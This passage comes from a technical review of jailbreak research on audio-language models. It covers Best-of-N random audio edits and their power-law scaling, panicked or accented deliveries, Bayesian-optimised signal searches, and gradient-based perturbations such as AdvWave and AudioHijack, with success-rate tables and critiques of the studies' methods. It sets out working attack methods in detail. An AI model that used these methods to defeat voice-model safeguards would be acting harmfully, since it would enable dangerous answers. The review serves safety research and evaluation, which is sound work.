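where S is the attack success rate, N is the number of attempts per request, and log is the natural logarithm. The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to the results. A larger b means that extra attempts help more. The fitted b was similar for many models, while a varied a lot.

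For example, if b = 0.3 and the success rate is 10% after 10 attempts, then a is about 4.6, and the formula gives the rates in the middle column below. The last column shows what the rates would be if all requests were equally hard. This b is only the starting value of the researchers' fitting procedure, not a measured result.

| Attempts per request | Formula with b = 0.3 | All requests equally hard |
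|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 32% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 75% | over 99.9% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log S, from 2.30 to 1.15, 0.58 and 0.29. More attempts therefore keep helping the attacker, but each further gain requires far more queries than the one before.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this slow growth. If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. But the average failure probability over many requests shrinks much more slowly, following a power law proportional to N^(−b).

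The very hard requests cause the difference. After N attempts, the attack has broken nearly all requests whose chance of success per attempt is well above 1/N and almost none of those whose chance is well below it. The share of requests still unbroken is therefore roughly the share whose chance is below 1/N. If 40% of requests have a chance below 1 in 100, 20% below 1 in 1,000, and 10% below 1 in 10,000, then every tenfold increase in attempts halves the number of unbroken requests, which is a power law with b of about 0.3.

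In mathematical terms, the density of requests near p = 0 must behave like C · p^(b−1). For large N, this gives

−log S ≈ C · Γ(b) · N^(−b),

where C is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, whose value is fixed once b is known. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, namely that a power law can arise only if the requests have this kind of distribution.

They checked the explanation on Best-of-N data for the same 159 requests. Success on each individual request followed the exponential curve, and the chances of success per attempt had the predicted tail of very small values. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The attack eventually broke every request on it, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average, and the success rate rose faster than any power law. Most or all of these data come from text attacks, since Claude and Llama 3 received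 no audio in the original study.

The derivation applies only at high success rates, where −log S is nearly equal to the failure rate, 1 − S. At a success rate of 10%, they are 2.30 and 0.90, so the good fit at small budgets is still unexplained.

The value of b depends on the requests as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because people who build benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulties. Adding many very hard requests to a test would flatten the curve without any change in the model.

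Hughes and colleagues say the trend indicates that Best-of-N may eventually break any request. The formula does approach 100% as N grows, but an experiment with 7,200 attempts cannot distinguish a request that has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding on each attempt from one that the model will never answer. If some requests are impossible, the curve will level off at a number of attempts that nobody has tested.

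### Predicting large attacks from small ones

A developer can use the formula to estimate the effect of an attack with many attempts without running it. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the result at 7,200. For audio, the average error was 2.5 percentage points. Across all types of input, the predictions tended to be too low for models on which the attack worked well, partly because the method assumed that any request that failed in all of the first 1,000 attempts would never succeed.

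Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, need only 100 attempts per request. They assume that the chances per attempt follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from the number of successes on each request. One of the two shape parameters, α, plays the role of b. The prediction for a larger budget N from a smaller one n is

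1 − S(N) ≈ (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α.

If the attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000, while the formula of Hughes and colleagues gives 77%. In tests on text attacks, predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

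Feng, Liu and colleagues also show that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text edits had a lower success rate than an attack called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but overtook it at 15 attempts. A test that sends each edited recording once can therefore make an attack look harmless when it would often succeed with more attempts.

### Separating the edits from repetition

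Language models' output is usually partly random, so sending the same recording again can produce a different answer. Some of Best-of-N's success must come from this repetition alone. To measure how much, Hughes and colleagues sent each unedited recording 500 times. With 500 edited versions of each recording instead, the success rate was three times as high on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as high on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

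The researchers' method of estimating success at smaller budgets probably favours the edits a little. They reshuffled the recorded attempts for each request many times. Because a run ends at its first success, reshuffling can only move that success earlier or leave it last, which makes the estimates too high at budgets below the full 7,200 attempts, such as 500. The unedited runs stopped at 500, so their final rate has no such bias. Given how widely the first successes were spread, the effect is probably much too small to explain a threefold difference.

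In a further experiment, varying the edits appeared to matter more than merely making them. With the same settings on every attempt, the success rate still rose with the number of attempts, but much more slowly than with random settings. Varying all six edits also worked better than varying four.

The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses words. The main tests used a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the most likely word each time, so a repeated recording should get almost the same answer, and most of the variation must come from the edits. Best-of-N still worked at 0 in audio tests with up to 1,200 tries, but it lost more of its success than in tests with text or images.

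Hughes and colleagues suggest that audio models filter their input heavily, which would remove part of the variation that the edits add. Their tests indicate, for example, that GPT-4o uses a speech detector that keeps some background sounds from reaching the model. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the design, so this remains a guess. The test at temperature 0 also doesn't fully separate the effect of the edits from random variation, because commercial interfaces can still give different answers to identical inputs.

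### Why a successful recording is hard to reuse

Hughes and colleagues tested whether successful Best-of-N recordings could be reused by sending each one to Gemini 1.5 Flash another 200 times. A few recordings worked often, which raised the average to 15% harmful answers, but the median was about 2%. For many of the recordings, the most likely answer was still harmless, and the attack had continued until an unlikely answer appeared.

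Small changes to a successful recording lowered the rate of harmful answers further. The speed edit produces a slightly different file each time. When the researchers applied the same settings again, the new clip sounded identical but differed slightly in more than half of its samples, and the rate fell from 14.6% to 9.7%. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" lowered it to 2.5%, and speeding up the original recording by 10% before the other edits cut it to about a tenth.

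Hughes and colleagues conclude that audio models are very sensitive to small changes in their input. But part of the decline comes from how the attack selects recordings. Best-of-N keeps a recording only because it worked, so the selected recordings work better on average than others with nearly the same settings. Almost any change would bring the success rate back towards the average, even if the sound lost no special property. Still, the decline after an inaudible change shows that details much finer than the six settings control affect the answer.

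The settings do not transfer well to other requests. The researchers applied 480 random combinations to all 159 requests, and no combination broke more than 4% of them (about six) on either Gemini model. The best combinations may simply have been lucky. A follow-up analysis included 902 successes. If these came from a single pass over the 76,320 edited recordings, the average success rate was about 1.2% per attempt, or roughly two requests per combination. Among 480 equally good combinations, chance alone would produce several that break five or six requests.

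More systematic searches also failed to find a universal edit:

- Combining the best individual edits by hand broke at most 5% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- Adding one edit at a time, and keeping it only if it helped, improved the success rate on the requests used for the search but not on new ones.
- An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts a population of settings towards the more successful ones, showed no steady improvement.

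The researchers also could not predict which attempts would succeed. They trained classifiers on the six settings and on Whisper's encoding of the original recording. The best classifier scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They found no connection between the topic of a request and the edits that worked on it.

The difficulty of the request was more predictable. For the recordings of human voices, the correlation between a request's difficulty on Gemini 1.5 Flash and on Gemini 1.5 Pro was 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. An attacker can therefore learn from one model which requests are likely to be easy on a related one, but still has to search for a working recording each time. This limits what attackers can share with each other, and a large attack usually leaves behind many failed attempts.

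### Twenty attempts on ten open models

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues, whose taxonomy separates signal edits from changes of delivery, tested newer open models with far fewer attempts per request. They turned 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection into synthetic speech and made 20 versions of each, counting a request as a success if any version produced a harmful answer. In the signal test, the versions differed in properties such as speed, pitch, volume, noise, echo and compression. For the delivery test, they synthesised each request again with a different accent, emotion, age, gender, pace or language. The table gives attack success rates without any added defence.

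| Model | Unedited speech | Signal edits | Changed delivery or language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% | 55% |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 19% | 40% | 66% |
| MiDashengLM 7B | 13% | 37% | 60% |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7% | 34% | 59% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 6% | 24% | 53% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 3% | 32% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat 8B | 0% | 3% | 44% |
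| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| **Average** | **7.1%** | **22.3%** | **45.8%** |

This study separates the effect of the edits from the effect of repetition more cleanly than the original did. The models always chose the most likely word, so sending the same recording again should change little. One of the 20 versions was the unedited recording. The rise from 7.1% to 22.3% must therefore come almost entirely from the 19 edited versions.

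Misheard words are also unlikely to explain most of the rise. The edits were much milder than those of Hughes and colleagues, with speed changes of at most 25%. In a sample of 160 edited recordings, Whisper's average word error rate was only 0.019. For the main test, the researchers replaced the source recording whenever an edited version had an error rate above 0.25.

Models vary widely around the average. Audio Flamingo 3 accounts for about a quarter of the total increase, while three models gained three points or less. The low rates for MOSS-Audio 4B are weak evidence of how well it recognises harm, because it also refused 56% of harmless requests.

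Some requests are also much easier to break than others. If every request had a 7.1% chance on every attempt, 20 attempts would break 77% of the requests. The measured rate is only 22.3%, because a model that refuses one version of a request tends to refuse the others too.

An automatic judge, the open safety classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, scored all the answers, and the researchers did not check every success by hand. The judge's agreement with human graders on a sample was 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Up to 2,000 answers from Qwen3-Omni led to only one success, which suggests that the judge rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a harmful answer. Its mistakes on vague or partial answers could still add up over 20 attempts.

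The 45.8% figure can't be attributed to delivery alone, because only 283 of the 2,000 recordings in that test were in English and the rest used translations into nine other languages. Models may have had less safety training in those languages, as Roh and colleagues suggested for their own results. The recordings were also new synthetic speech, so this part of the study goes beyond editing an existing recording.

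Feng and colleagues also measured how long each attack took, including the time to prepare the audio, get the answers and judge them. Three of the attacks in the table below use only one recording, but a language model rewords the request first. Narrative framing puts the request into a role-play, a literal attack adds explicit instructions to comply, and content dilution surrounds the request with harmless tasks.

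| Attack | Attack success rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Content dilution | 16.5% | 11.2 |
| Literal attack | 17.6% | 10.7 |
| Signal edits, 20 versions | 22.3% | 58.5 |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 11.9 |
| Changed delivery or language, 20 versions | 45.8% | 74.8 |

On these models, narrative framing succeeded more often than signal edits and took about a fifth of the time, so it was the better choice for an attacker who was free to change the wording. More than half of the signal attack's time went into editing the audio, which an attacker could do in advance or on several processors at once. Without those shortcuts, 7,200 versions of one request would take almost six hours at the measured pace of about three seconds per version.

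### A re-run with lower success rates

In July 2026, Qian and Li reported a re-run of Best-of-N with about 7,000 edited versions per request. The attack succeeded on 41.0% of requests on Qwen2-Audio and 13.2% on GPT-4o. In the original study, Hughes and colleagues measured 71% on GPT-4o and did not test Qwen2-Audio.

Qian and Li attribute the difference to their stricter judging, a majority vote among Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama Guard 3 and a keyword classifier. Hughes and colleagues were more lenient towards incomplete answers, but they set a minimum length and had people read every flagged answer. It is not obvious that a vote among three automatic judges would reject more than four fifths of the answers that people had accepted as successes.

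The two studies also differed in other ways. The two GPT-4o interfaces may have used different model versions or safeguards. The original study used only requests from HarmBench, read aloud by people, while Qian and Li also took requests from AdvBench and used synthetic speech in their main experiments. They also reimplemented the attack, and their paper does not describe the edits in enough detail to show whether they matched the original ones.

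It is unclear how many requests the re-run covered. The paper's main results are for 95 requests, but neither 41.0% nor 13.2% corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 95. The percentages may come from a different set of requests or from an average over several runs. The paper gives no counts for them, so readers can't calculate how uncertain they are.

The re-run is therefore weak evidence that the original success rates were wrong, but it shows that they may not carry over to a different interface, set of requests or judge. To find the cause of the gap, researchers could have both sets of judges score the same stored answers. If the two success rates were then close, judging would explain most of the difference. Otherwise, the cause would have to be the model, the requests or the edits.

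The re-run is more useful for comparing attacks within the same study. In that study, six versions of each request that differed only in delivery succeeded more often than thousands of random edits, on both Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o.

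## Changing how the words are spoken

A signal edit can make a calm speaker sound faster or higher, but not frightened, because fear changes pitch, timing, loudness and voice quality together, and differently from one syllable to the next. Researchers test whether such changes weaken a model's refusals by keeping the words of a harmful request fixed and varying only the delivery. Qian and Li call their version of this attack PJ-Break, and its six deliveries outperformed thousands of random edits.

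### What an attacker with only a recording can do

Apart from small tests with human speakers, the jailbreak studies below all synthesise each spoken version of a request from text. None of them changes the delivery of an existing recording. Qian and Li used a commercial synthesiser from Microsoft. *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used CosyVoice 2, an open synthesiser that imitates the style of a short reference clip.

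An attacker who has only a recording can still use this method by transcribing the request and having a synthesiser read it out. This loses the original voice, but most jailbreaks don't need it because the model answers any speaker. If the system also checks who is speaking, the attacker needs voice cloning, in which a synthesiser copies a voice from a sample. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, a 2026 study of how people experience voice bias, used cloning to produce the same 40 questions in 12 voices.

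To make a cloned voice sound panicked, an attacker may need a clip of the victim panicking. The synthesiser in *Voxtral TTS* (2026), for example, has no emotion setting and takes the emotion from the voice sample.

Having only a recording is therefore rarely a practical obstacle, although the method relies on a synthesiser and not on signal edits.

### Six deliveries of the same request

Qian and Li took 100 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and synthesised each in six deliveries. They dropped three requests because the speech did not match the text closely enough, one because of poor audio and one because it was a duplicate. They equalised the average loudness so that an angry voice could not succeed just by being louder. The table shows the results for the remaining 95 requests on Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024. They tried each request once in each delivery.

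| Delivery | Successes out of 95 | Words per minute | Pitch variation (neutral = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Panic | 38 | 185 | 2.4 |
| Anger | 35 | 175 | 1.8 |
| Fast | 32 | 235 | 1.1 |
| Commanding | 29 | 140 | 0.9 |
| Whisper | 28 | 120 | 0.4 |
| Any of the six | 44 | – | – |

Repetition can't explain the increase from 4 to 38, since both figures are for a single attempt. No single property in the table explains it either. Panicked speech is faster than neutral speech and varies more in pitch, while whispering is slower and varies less, yet both worked far better than the neutral voice.

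The deliveries mostly succeeded on the same requests. If their successes had been independent, the six together would have broken about 84 of the 95 requests. The five deliveries that use the same female voice together broke 40 requests, only two more than panic alone. On average, each of those 40 requests succeeded in more than three of the five deliveries. This pattern suggests that the model only narrowly refuses some requests, and that almost any unusual delivery can get it to comply with them. It fits one of Qian and Li's explanations, that safety training contains too little emotionally intense speech.

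The model does not have to recognize that the speaker is frightened. *VocalGrad* (2026) found that audio-language models do little better than chance at telling whether a voice's pitch or speed has gone up or down. Even with worked examples, the open models MiMo-Audio and Step-Audio 2 mini averaged 49.9% and 51.0% on the whole test, where guessing would score 50%.

The commanding delivery succeeded 29 times, perhaps partly because its voice was male. Several acoustic properties also change together in each delivery. Qian and Li also acknowledge that the model may have misheard some words and that nearly all the speech is English from one synthesiser.

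Signal edits that resemble two of these deliveries had almost no effect on the same model. The fast delivery is about 1.6 times as fast as the neutral one and raised the success rate by 29 percentage points. Jailbreak-AudioBench tested 15 signal edits on Qwen2-Audio, including a speed-up to 1.5 times normal, and none raised the rate by more than 1.1 points. The synthesised whisper added 25 points, but when Roh and colleagues applied a whisper effect to finished recordings, the rate for English fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. A synthesiser may change details that these edits don't, such as which sounds a hurried speaker shortens. The requests and test settings also differed, so the cause is unclear.

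### GPT-4o and human speakers

On GPT-4o's audio preview, the six deliveries together succeeded on 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%), while a single neutral recording succeeded on two (2.1%). Part of this difference may come from having six attempts instead of one. Six independent attempts with a 2.1% chance each would succeed on about 12% of requests. Repeated attempts at the same request usually succeed less often than independent ones would, so delivery probably contributed something. But the paper gives no results for single deliveries on GPT-4o, which would show how much delivery contributed. The same problem affects the result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the six deliveries together reached 21.2% and the controls 2.3% to 3.4%.

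In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) mainly study requests hidden in spoken stories, which changes the wording. As a smaller check, they also synthesised plain requests in a neutral and an urgent voice. The urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about two and four additional successes out of 300 requests. For openly harmful requests, a single change of delivery therefore had little effect on these two commercial models.

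Qian and Li also asked three people to record the same 20 requests. The attack succeeded on 25 of 60 recordings (42%) when the speakers were coached to sound panicked and on 19 of 60 (32%) when they used a commanding tone. These rates are close to those for synthetic speech on Qwen2-Audio, so the attack does not seem to depend on artefacts of the synthesiser. However, Qian and Li report no results for the same people speaking calmly, so it is unclear how much the panic contributed. The 60 recordings are also weaker evidence than 60 separate requests, because they repeat 20 requests in three voices. The attack still worked, but less often, when the researchers played synthetic recordings from a phone one metre away, though they give no counts.

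### Emotional wording and emotional voices

People who sound frightened usually choose different words as well. To separate the effects of tone and wording, Qian and Li added urgent, angry or authoritative phrases to the requests and tested all four combinations on Qwen2-Audio.

| | Flat voice | Emotional voice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 4 of 95 | 44 of 95 |
| Emotional wording | 11 of 95 | 48 of 95 |

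The 44 successes equal the total for all six deliveries, while the 4 come from one attempt per request. The paper doesn't state how many attempts the emotional wording had. If it had only one, the fairest comparison is with panic alone, which succeeded on 38 requests. That is still far more than the 11 for emotional wording, so the voice mattered more than the added phrases. Adding emotional wording to an emotional voice produced only four more successes, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.13).

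StyleBreak, which Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, attributes more of the effect to wording. In the full attack, GPT-4 rewrites the request in an emotional style, CosyVoice 2 reads it in a voice with a chosen emotion, age and gender, and a small neural network learns which of 70 styles to use for each request. The researchers added these three parts one at a time and allowed three attempts per request.

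| Version of the attack | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain synthetic speech | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| With emotional rewriting | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| With a styled voice as well | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
| With learned choice of style | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

On average across the four models, the rewriting adds 7.6 percentage points, the styled voice 7.1 and the learned choice 7.7. Delivery alone therefore accounts for about a third of the total increase. The gain from the learned choice can't be attributed to just voice or just wording, because the chosen emotion determines both.

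Qian and Li probably reached a different conclusion about wording than Li and colleagues because they changed it in a different way. Qian and Li added phrases around a request. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to restructure the sentence as a question, which can hide a harmful purpose regardless of how emotional the question sounds.

Li and colleagues also varied the voice while keeping the original wording. An emotional voice raised the success rate by about 9 points on average. The rate was 13.3 points higher for elderly voices than for children's voices, and 8.3 points higher for male voices than for female voices. Li and colleagues conclude that the models resist higher-pitched voices better. But age and gender affect much more about a voice than its pitch, and the most successful delivery in PJ-Break was panic, which has a higher average pitch than neutral speech.

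When Qian and Li reimplemented StyleBreak with six attempts, it succeeded on 27 of their 95 requests (28%) on Qwen2-Audio. This is close to the original 30.5%, although the requests and judges were different.

### A larger study with much smaller effects

The 2025 emotion study by Feng and colleagues, presented at ICASSP 2026, is the most carefully controlled of these experiments. The researchers synthesised all 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions, each at low, medium and high intensity, for a total of 8,320 recordings. They kept the speaker's characteristics fixed and remade any emotional recording unless at least three trained annotators agreed on its emotion and intensity. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

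The table gives the share of harmful answers for the neutral voice and for the emotions with the lowest and highest rates on each model.

| Model | Neutral | Lowest emotion | Highest emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
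| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| SpeechGPT | 17.5% | 12.8% | 16.4% |
| SALMONN-7B | 34.2% | 21.7% | 32.2% |
| Typhoon-Audio | 64.0% | 67.5% | 71.8% |
| SALMONN-13B | 72.9% | 70.8% | 81.0% |

The most effective emotion varied by model, and on SpeechGPT and SALMONN-7B the neutral voice produced more harmful answers than any emotional one. On the models with low rates, even the most effective emotion usually added only one or two points.

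The results show that emotional intensity can matter, but they provide little evidence for the study's best-known finding, that moderate emotion is the most dangerous. The researchers took the emotion with the highest rate on each model and compared its three intensities. Medium intensity had the highest rate on five of the ten models, low on two and high on two, with a tie on the tenth. If intensity made no difference, medium would still come first on at least five of nine models about one time in seven. The largest differences also go against the finding. High-intensity anger raised MiniCPM's rate to 16.9%, from 3.7% at medium intensity, and medium-intensity disgust had the lowest rate of the three levels on SALMONN-13B.

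Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the angry recordings in this study, compared with 37% in PJ-Break. Differences in judging are unlikely to explain the gap, because about 97% of the model's answers to the angry recordings in this study contained a stock refusal phrase. Differences in the requests, the synthesisers, the written instruction sent with the audio or the model's settings are more likely causes. Feng and colleagues published their recordings, while Qian and Li withheld theirs to prevent misuse. Testing the public recordings with PJ-Break's settings would show whether the audio or the test procedure makes the difference. Until then, the large effect in PJ-Break is hard to generalise, even to other tests of the same model.

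### Accents

Roh and colleagues tested two kinds of computer-generated accented English on five open models. For what they call natural accents, they used voices trained on English speakers from countries such as Kenya and Singapore. For synthetic accents, they had voices built for another language read the English text. They tested 400 requests in each accent.

| Voice | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
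| US English | 2.0% |
| Six natural accents | 2.1% to 3.2% |
| Chinese voice reading English | 2.8% |
| Tamil voice reading English | 6.0% |
| Korean voice reading English | 13.1% |
| Spanish voice reading English | 14.1% |
| Portuguese voice reading English | 15.7% |
| Arabic voice reading English | 18.7% |
| Japanese voice reading English | 19.3% |

The natural accents made almost no difference, although they are closer than the synthetic ones to how people with these accents speak. A voice built for Japanese may lack some English sounds and replace them with the nearest Japanese ones, so the models may have misrecognized many of the words. The high rates in the lower half of the table may reflect these garbled words more than accent. The paper reports word error rates for edited recordings with natural accents but not for those with synthetic accents.

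Changing the language is a different test because translation replaces all the words. The models' higher rate for German requests is therefore not evidence of how a German accent in English would affect them. The Best-of-N test of delivery by Feng and colleagues has the same limitation.

### Unequal treatment of people who attack nothing

PJ-Break succeeded on 10 of 15 requests about self-harm, its highest rate for any category, though the categories contain too few requests to rank reliably. Qian and Li suggest that the model may take a distressed voice as a sign of a crisis that calls for immediate help. Attackers use a panicked voice deliberately, but a person in danger may be unable to avoid sounding panicked. If the effect is real, the people who sound most distressed are the most likely to receive dangerous answers about self-harm.

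Accents could create a similar inequality in poor acoustic conditions. When Roh and colleagues added the reverberation of an ordinary room, unsafe answers rose to 26% for US English and to between 30% and 33% for the six natural accents. The gap was much wider with the guitar reverberation, at 18% for US English and 31% to 40% for the accents. Recognition errors explain part of this, but probably not all. Whisper's word error rate there was only slightly higher for the Philippine accent (0.19) than for US English (0.16), yet unsafe answers were much more common (31% compared with 18%). Each accent had only one voice, so the differences could also come from the individual voices.

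Models can also fail by ignoring a voice that should change the answer. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that are harmless from a calm adult, such as how to use a power drill, in the voice of a child, an angry person or someone with slurred speech. The researchers reminded the models that the speaker's voice might matter. The table shows how often each model acknowledged the risk by adding a warning or declining to answer. The last row gives the safest result from text models that received the same request with the cue written out.

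| Model | Child's voice | Angry voice | Slurred speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.5% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3% | 20.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.5% | 16.3% | 76.1% |
| Text models told of the cue | 92.5% | 88.8% | 100.0% |

Wang and colleagues found that the leading models could usually identify such cues when asked directly, but often failed to act on them. But most models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text.

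The quality of ordinary answers also varies with the speaker. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), answers to women with Eastern European accents had the lowest average helpfulness score, 3.15, compared with 3.62 for women with Southern British accents. Human raters found larger differences in quality between accents than the automatic judge did. *VIBE* (2026) used real recordings of non-native English speakers and measured how much the content of open-ended answers shifted with accent. The shift was statistically significant for DeSTA in all five tasks and for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in three.

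Benchmarks may understate these differences when they remove speech that a recogniser transcribes poorly, which includes some of the speech that voice systems are most likely to handle badly. Wang and colleagues discarded every synthetic clip with a word error rate above 5%, which makes it easier to separate misheard words from biased decisions. This filter excluded 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese.

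## What guided search and gradient access add

Best-of-N draws random settings for each attempt, regardless of the model's earlier responses. A guided search uses those responses to choose the next settings. An attacker who also has the model's weights can calculate how to change every sample of a recording.

### Searching for better settings

For AJailBench, Song and colleagues chose the edits with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to predict which settings are worth trying next. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each trial. One selects a combination of the seven edits in their toolkit, and the other sets the strength. After each trial, the program scores the model's answer r:

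S(r) = max cos(emb(r), emb(q)), taken over all refusals q in a list.

Here, emb turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos measures how similar two such lists are. A high score means the answer resembles a standard refusal, so the search looks for settings with a low score. The search is black-box because it needs only the visible answer.

The first ten trials spread the settings over the whole range. The program then splits all trials so far into the best 10% and the rest, and estimates how common each setting p is among the best, l(p), and among the rest, g(p). It draws 24 candidates from l(p) and tries the one with the highest ratio l(p)/g(p). For example, if strong speed changes make up 30% of the best trials and 10% of the rest, their ratio is 3, and the next trial will probably use one. This repeats until the query budget runs out, but the paper does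 not give its size.

The table shows the results for the original recordings and for the ones the search produced. The last column gives the change in the share of answers that violate OpenAI's usage policies.

| Model | Attack success rate, unedited | Attack success rate, after search | Change in policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% | 73.7% | −2.0 points |
| DiVA | 58.0% | 67.4% | −7.7 points |
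| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% | 52.6% | −12.7 points |
| SALMONN | 35.6% | 43.3% | −10.6 points |
| GPT-4o mini audio (December 2024) | 23.5% | 31.4% | −10.1 points |

The rates for unedited recordings are high because the requests already contain jailbreak wording that had worked on ChatGPT. The search added 3.5 to 12.6 percentage points, but it only looked for answers that don't resemble a refusal, so a confused answer scores as well as a harmful one. A search that used a judge's harmfulness score instead would test the method better.

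The gains are also uncertain because the paper reports two attack success rates for the same unedited recordings on SALMONN, 13.7% in its main results and 35.6% elsewhere. It does not explain this difference of 22 points, which is larger than any gain from the search.

It is unclear whether the guidance helped, because Song and colleagues did not compare it with the same number of random trials. The search used each of the seven edits about equally often, roughly 12% to 16% of the time, so it did not find one that was clearly best. Similarly, the evolutionary algorithm that Hughes and colleagues used showed no steady improvement.

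Guided search works well when similar settings give similar results. In the Kenansville attack, for example, removing more of a recording generally causes more transcription errors. Refusals are much less regular. In the Best-of-N experiments, even inaudible differences between clips affected the answers, and past trials are a poor guide if the model reacts to details that the settings don't control.

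Searching over the wording is far more efficient. In the black-box attack in *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024), a language model rewrote each request based on feedback from a judge, and nearly every request got past GPT-4o's speech interface within 30 queries.

### Optimising every sample

With the weights of the model, an attacker can search for a perturbation δ, a separate small change to each sample, that makes the model produce a chosen output y. The usual method is to minimise

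L(M(x + δ), y) + α · ‖δ‖,

where x is the original recording and M is the model. The first term, the loss, measures how unlikely the chosen output is. The second measures the size of the perturbation, and α sets how much weight it gets.

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probability of each word piece in y, given the pieces before it. Suppose y has eight pieces and the model gives each a probability of 1%. The loss is then 8 · 4.6, or about 37, and the probability of the whole output is 10⁻¹⁶. If the attacker raises each probability to 99%, the loss falls to 0.08 and the probability of the whole output rises to 92%.

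To find out which way to change the recording, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for all 48,000 samples of the three-second example clip. An attacker without the weights would have to change one sample at a time and measure the effect, which would take about 48,000 queries for a single step, and would also need the model's internal probabilities. The attacker then changes every sample slightly in the direction that lowers the loss,

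δ ← δ − η · sign(gradient),

where η is the step size, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

The approach goes back to Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), which showed how to alter any recording so that a speech recogniser outputs a transcript the attacker chose. With an audio-language model, the target output y is usually only the beginning of an answer, such as a sentence agreeing to help. The model still has to supply the harmful content, so forcing the first sentence doesn't guarantee a jailbreak.

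Kang and colleagues found that models differ in how they begin their answers, and that the optimisation often fails if the target first sentence, y, is unlike the model's usual openings. They therefore replace each harmful request with a similar harmless one, see how the model begins its answer, and adapt that opening to the harmful request. This worked better than aiming for "Sure!" every time.

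Gradients are also harder to use against models that convert sound into discrete tokens. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the token the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. AdvWave avoids this by working in two phases. It first finds a sequence of tokens that leads to the chosen answer, then optimises the sound until the encoder produces those tokens. AudioHijack, the attack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), needs only one phase. It computes gradients as if the model received a weighted mixture of tokens, in which a small change to the sound slightly shifts the weights.

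### What the attacker can make the model say

AdvWave uses gradients to jailbreak three open models. Kang and colleagues turned the 520 AdvBench requests into synthetic speech and appended optimised noise to each. The attack success rate, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from 1.5% to 88.4% on Qwen2-Audio, from 5.3% to 60.3% on SpeechGPT, and from 52.3% to 75.1% on Llama-Omni.

In *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (unrelated to AJailBench, despite the similar title), Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open models. They used 50 AdvBench requests and left out any that a model already answered without an attack. When they optimised a perturbation for each request separately, the attack succeeded on at least 46% of the remaining requests for every model.

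They also tested an attacker who can't change what the user says but can play a sound right after it. The attacker tried to make the model answer ordinary questions with one fixed, rude refusal, and succeeded nearly every time. This is weak evidence of how well jailbreaks would work, because a fixed sentence is an easier target than coherent harmful instructions, and safety training rarely covers such a case.

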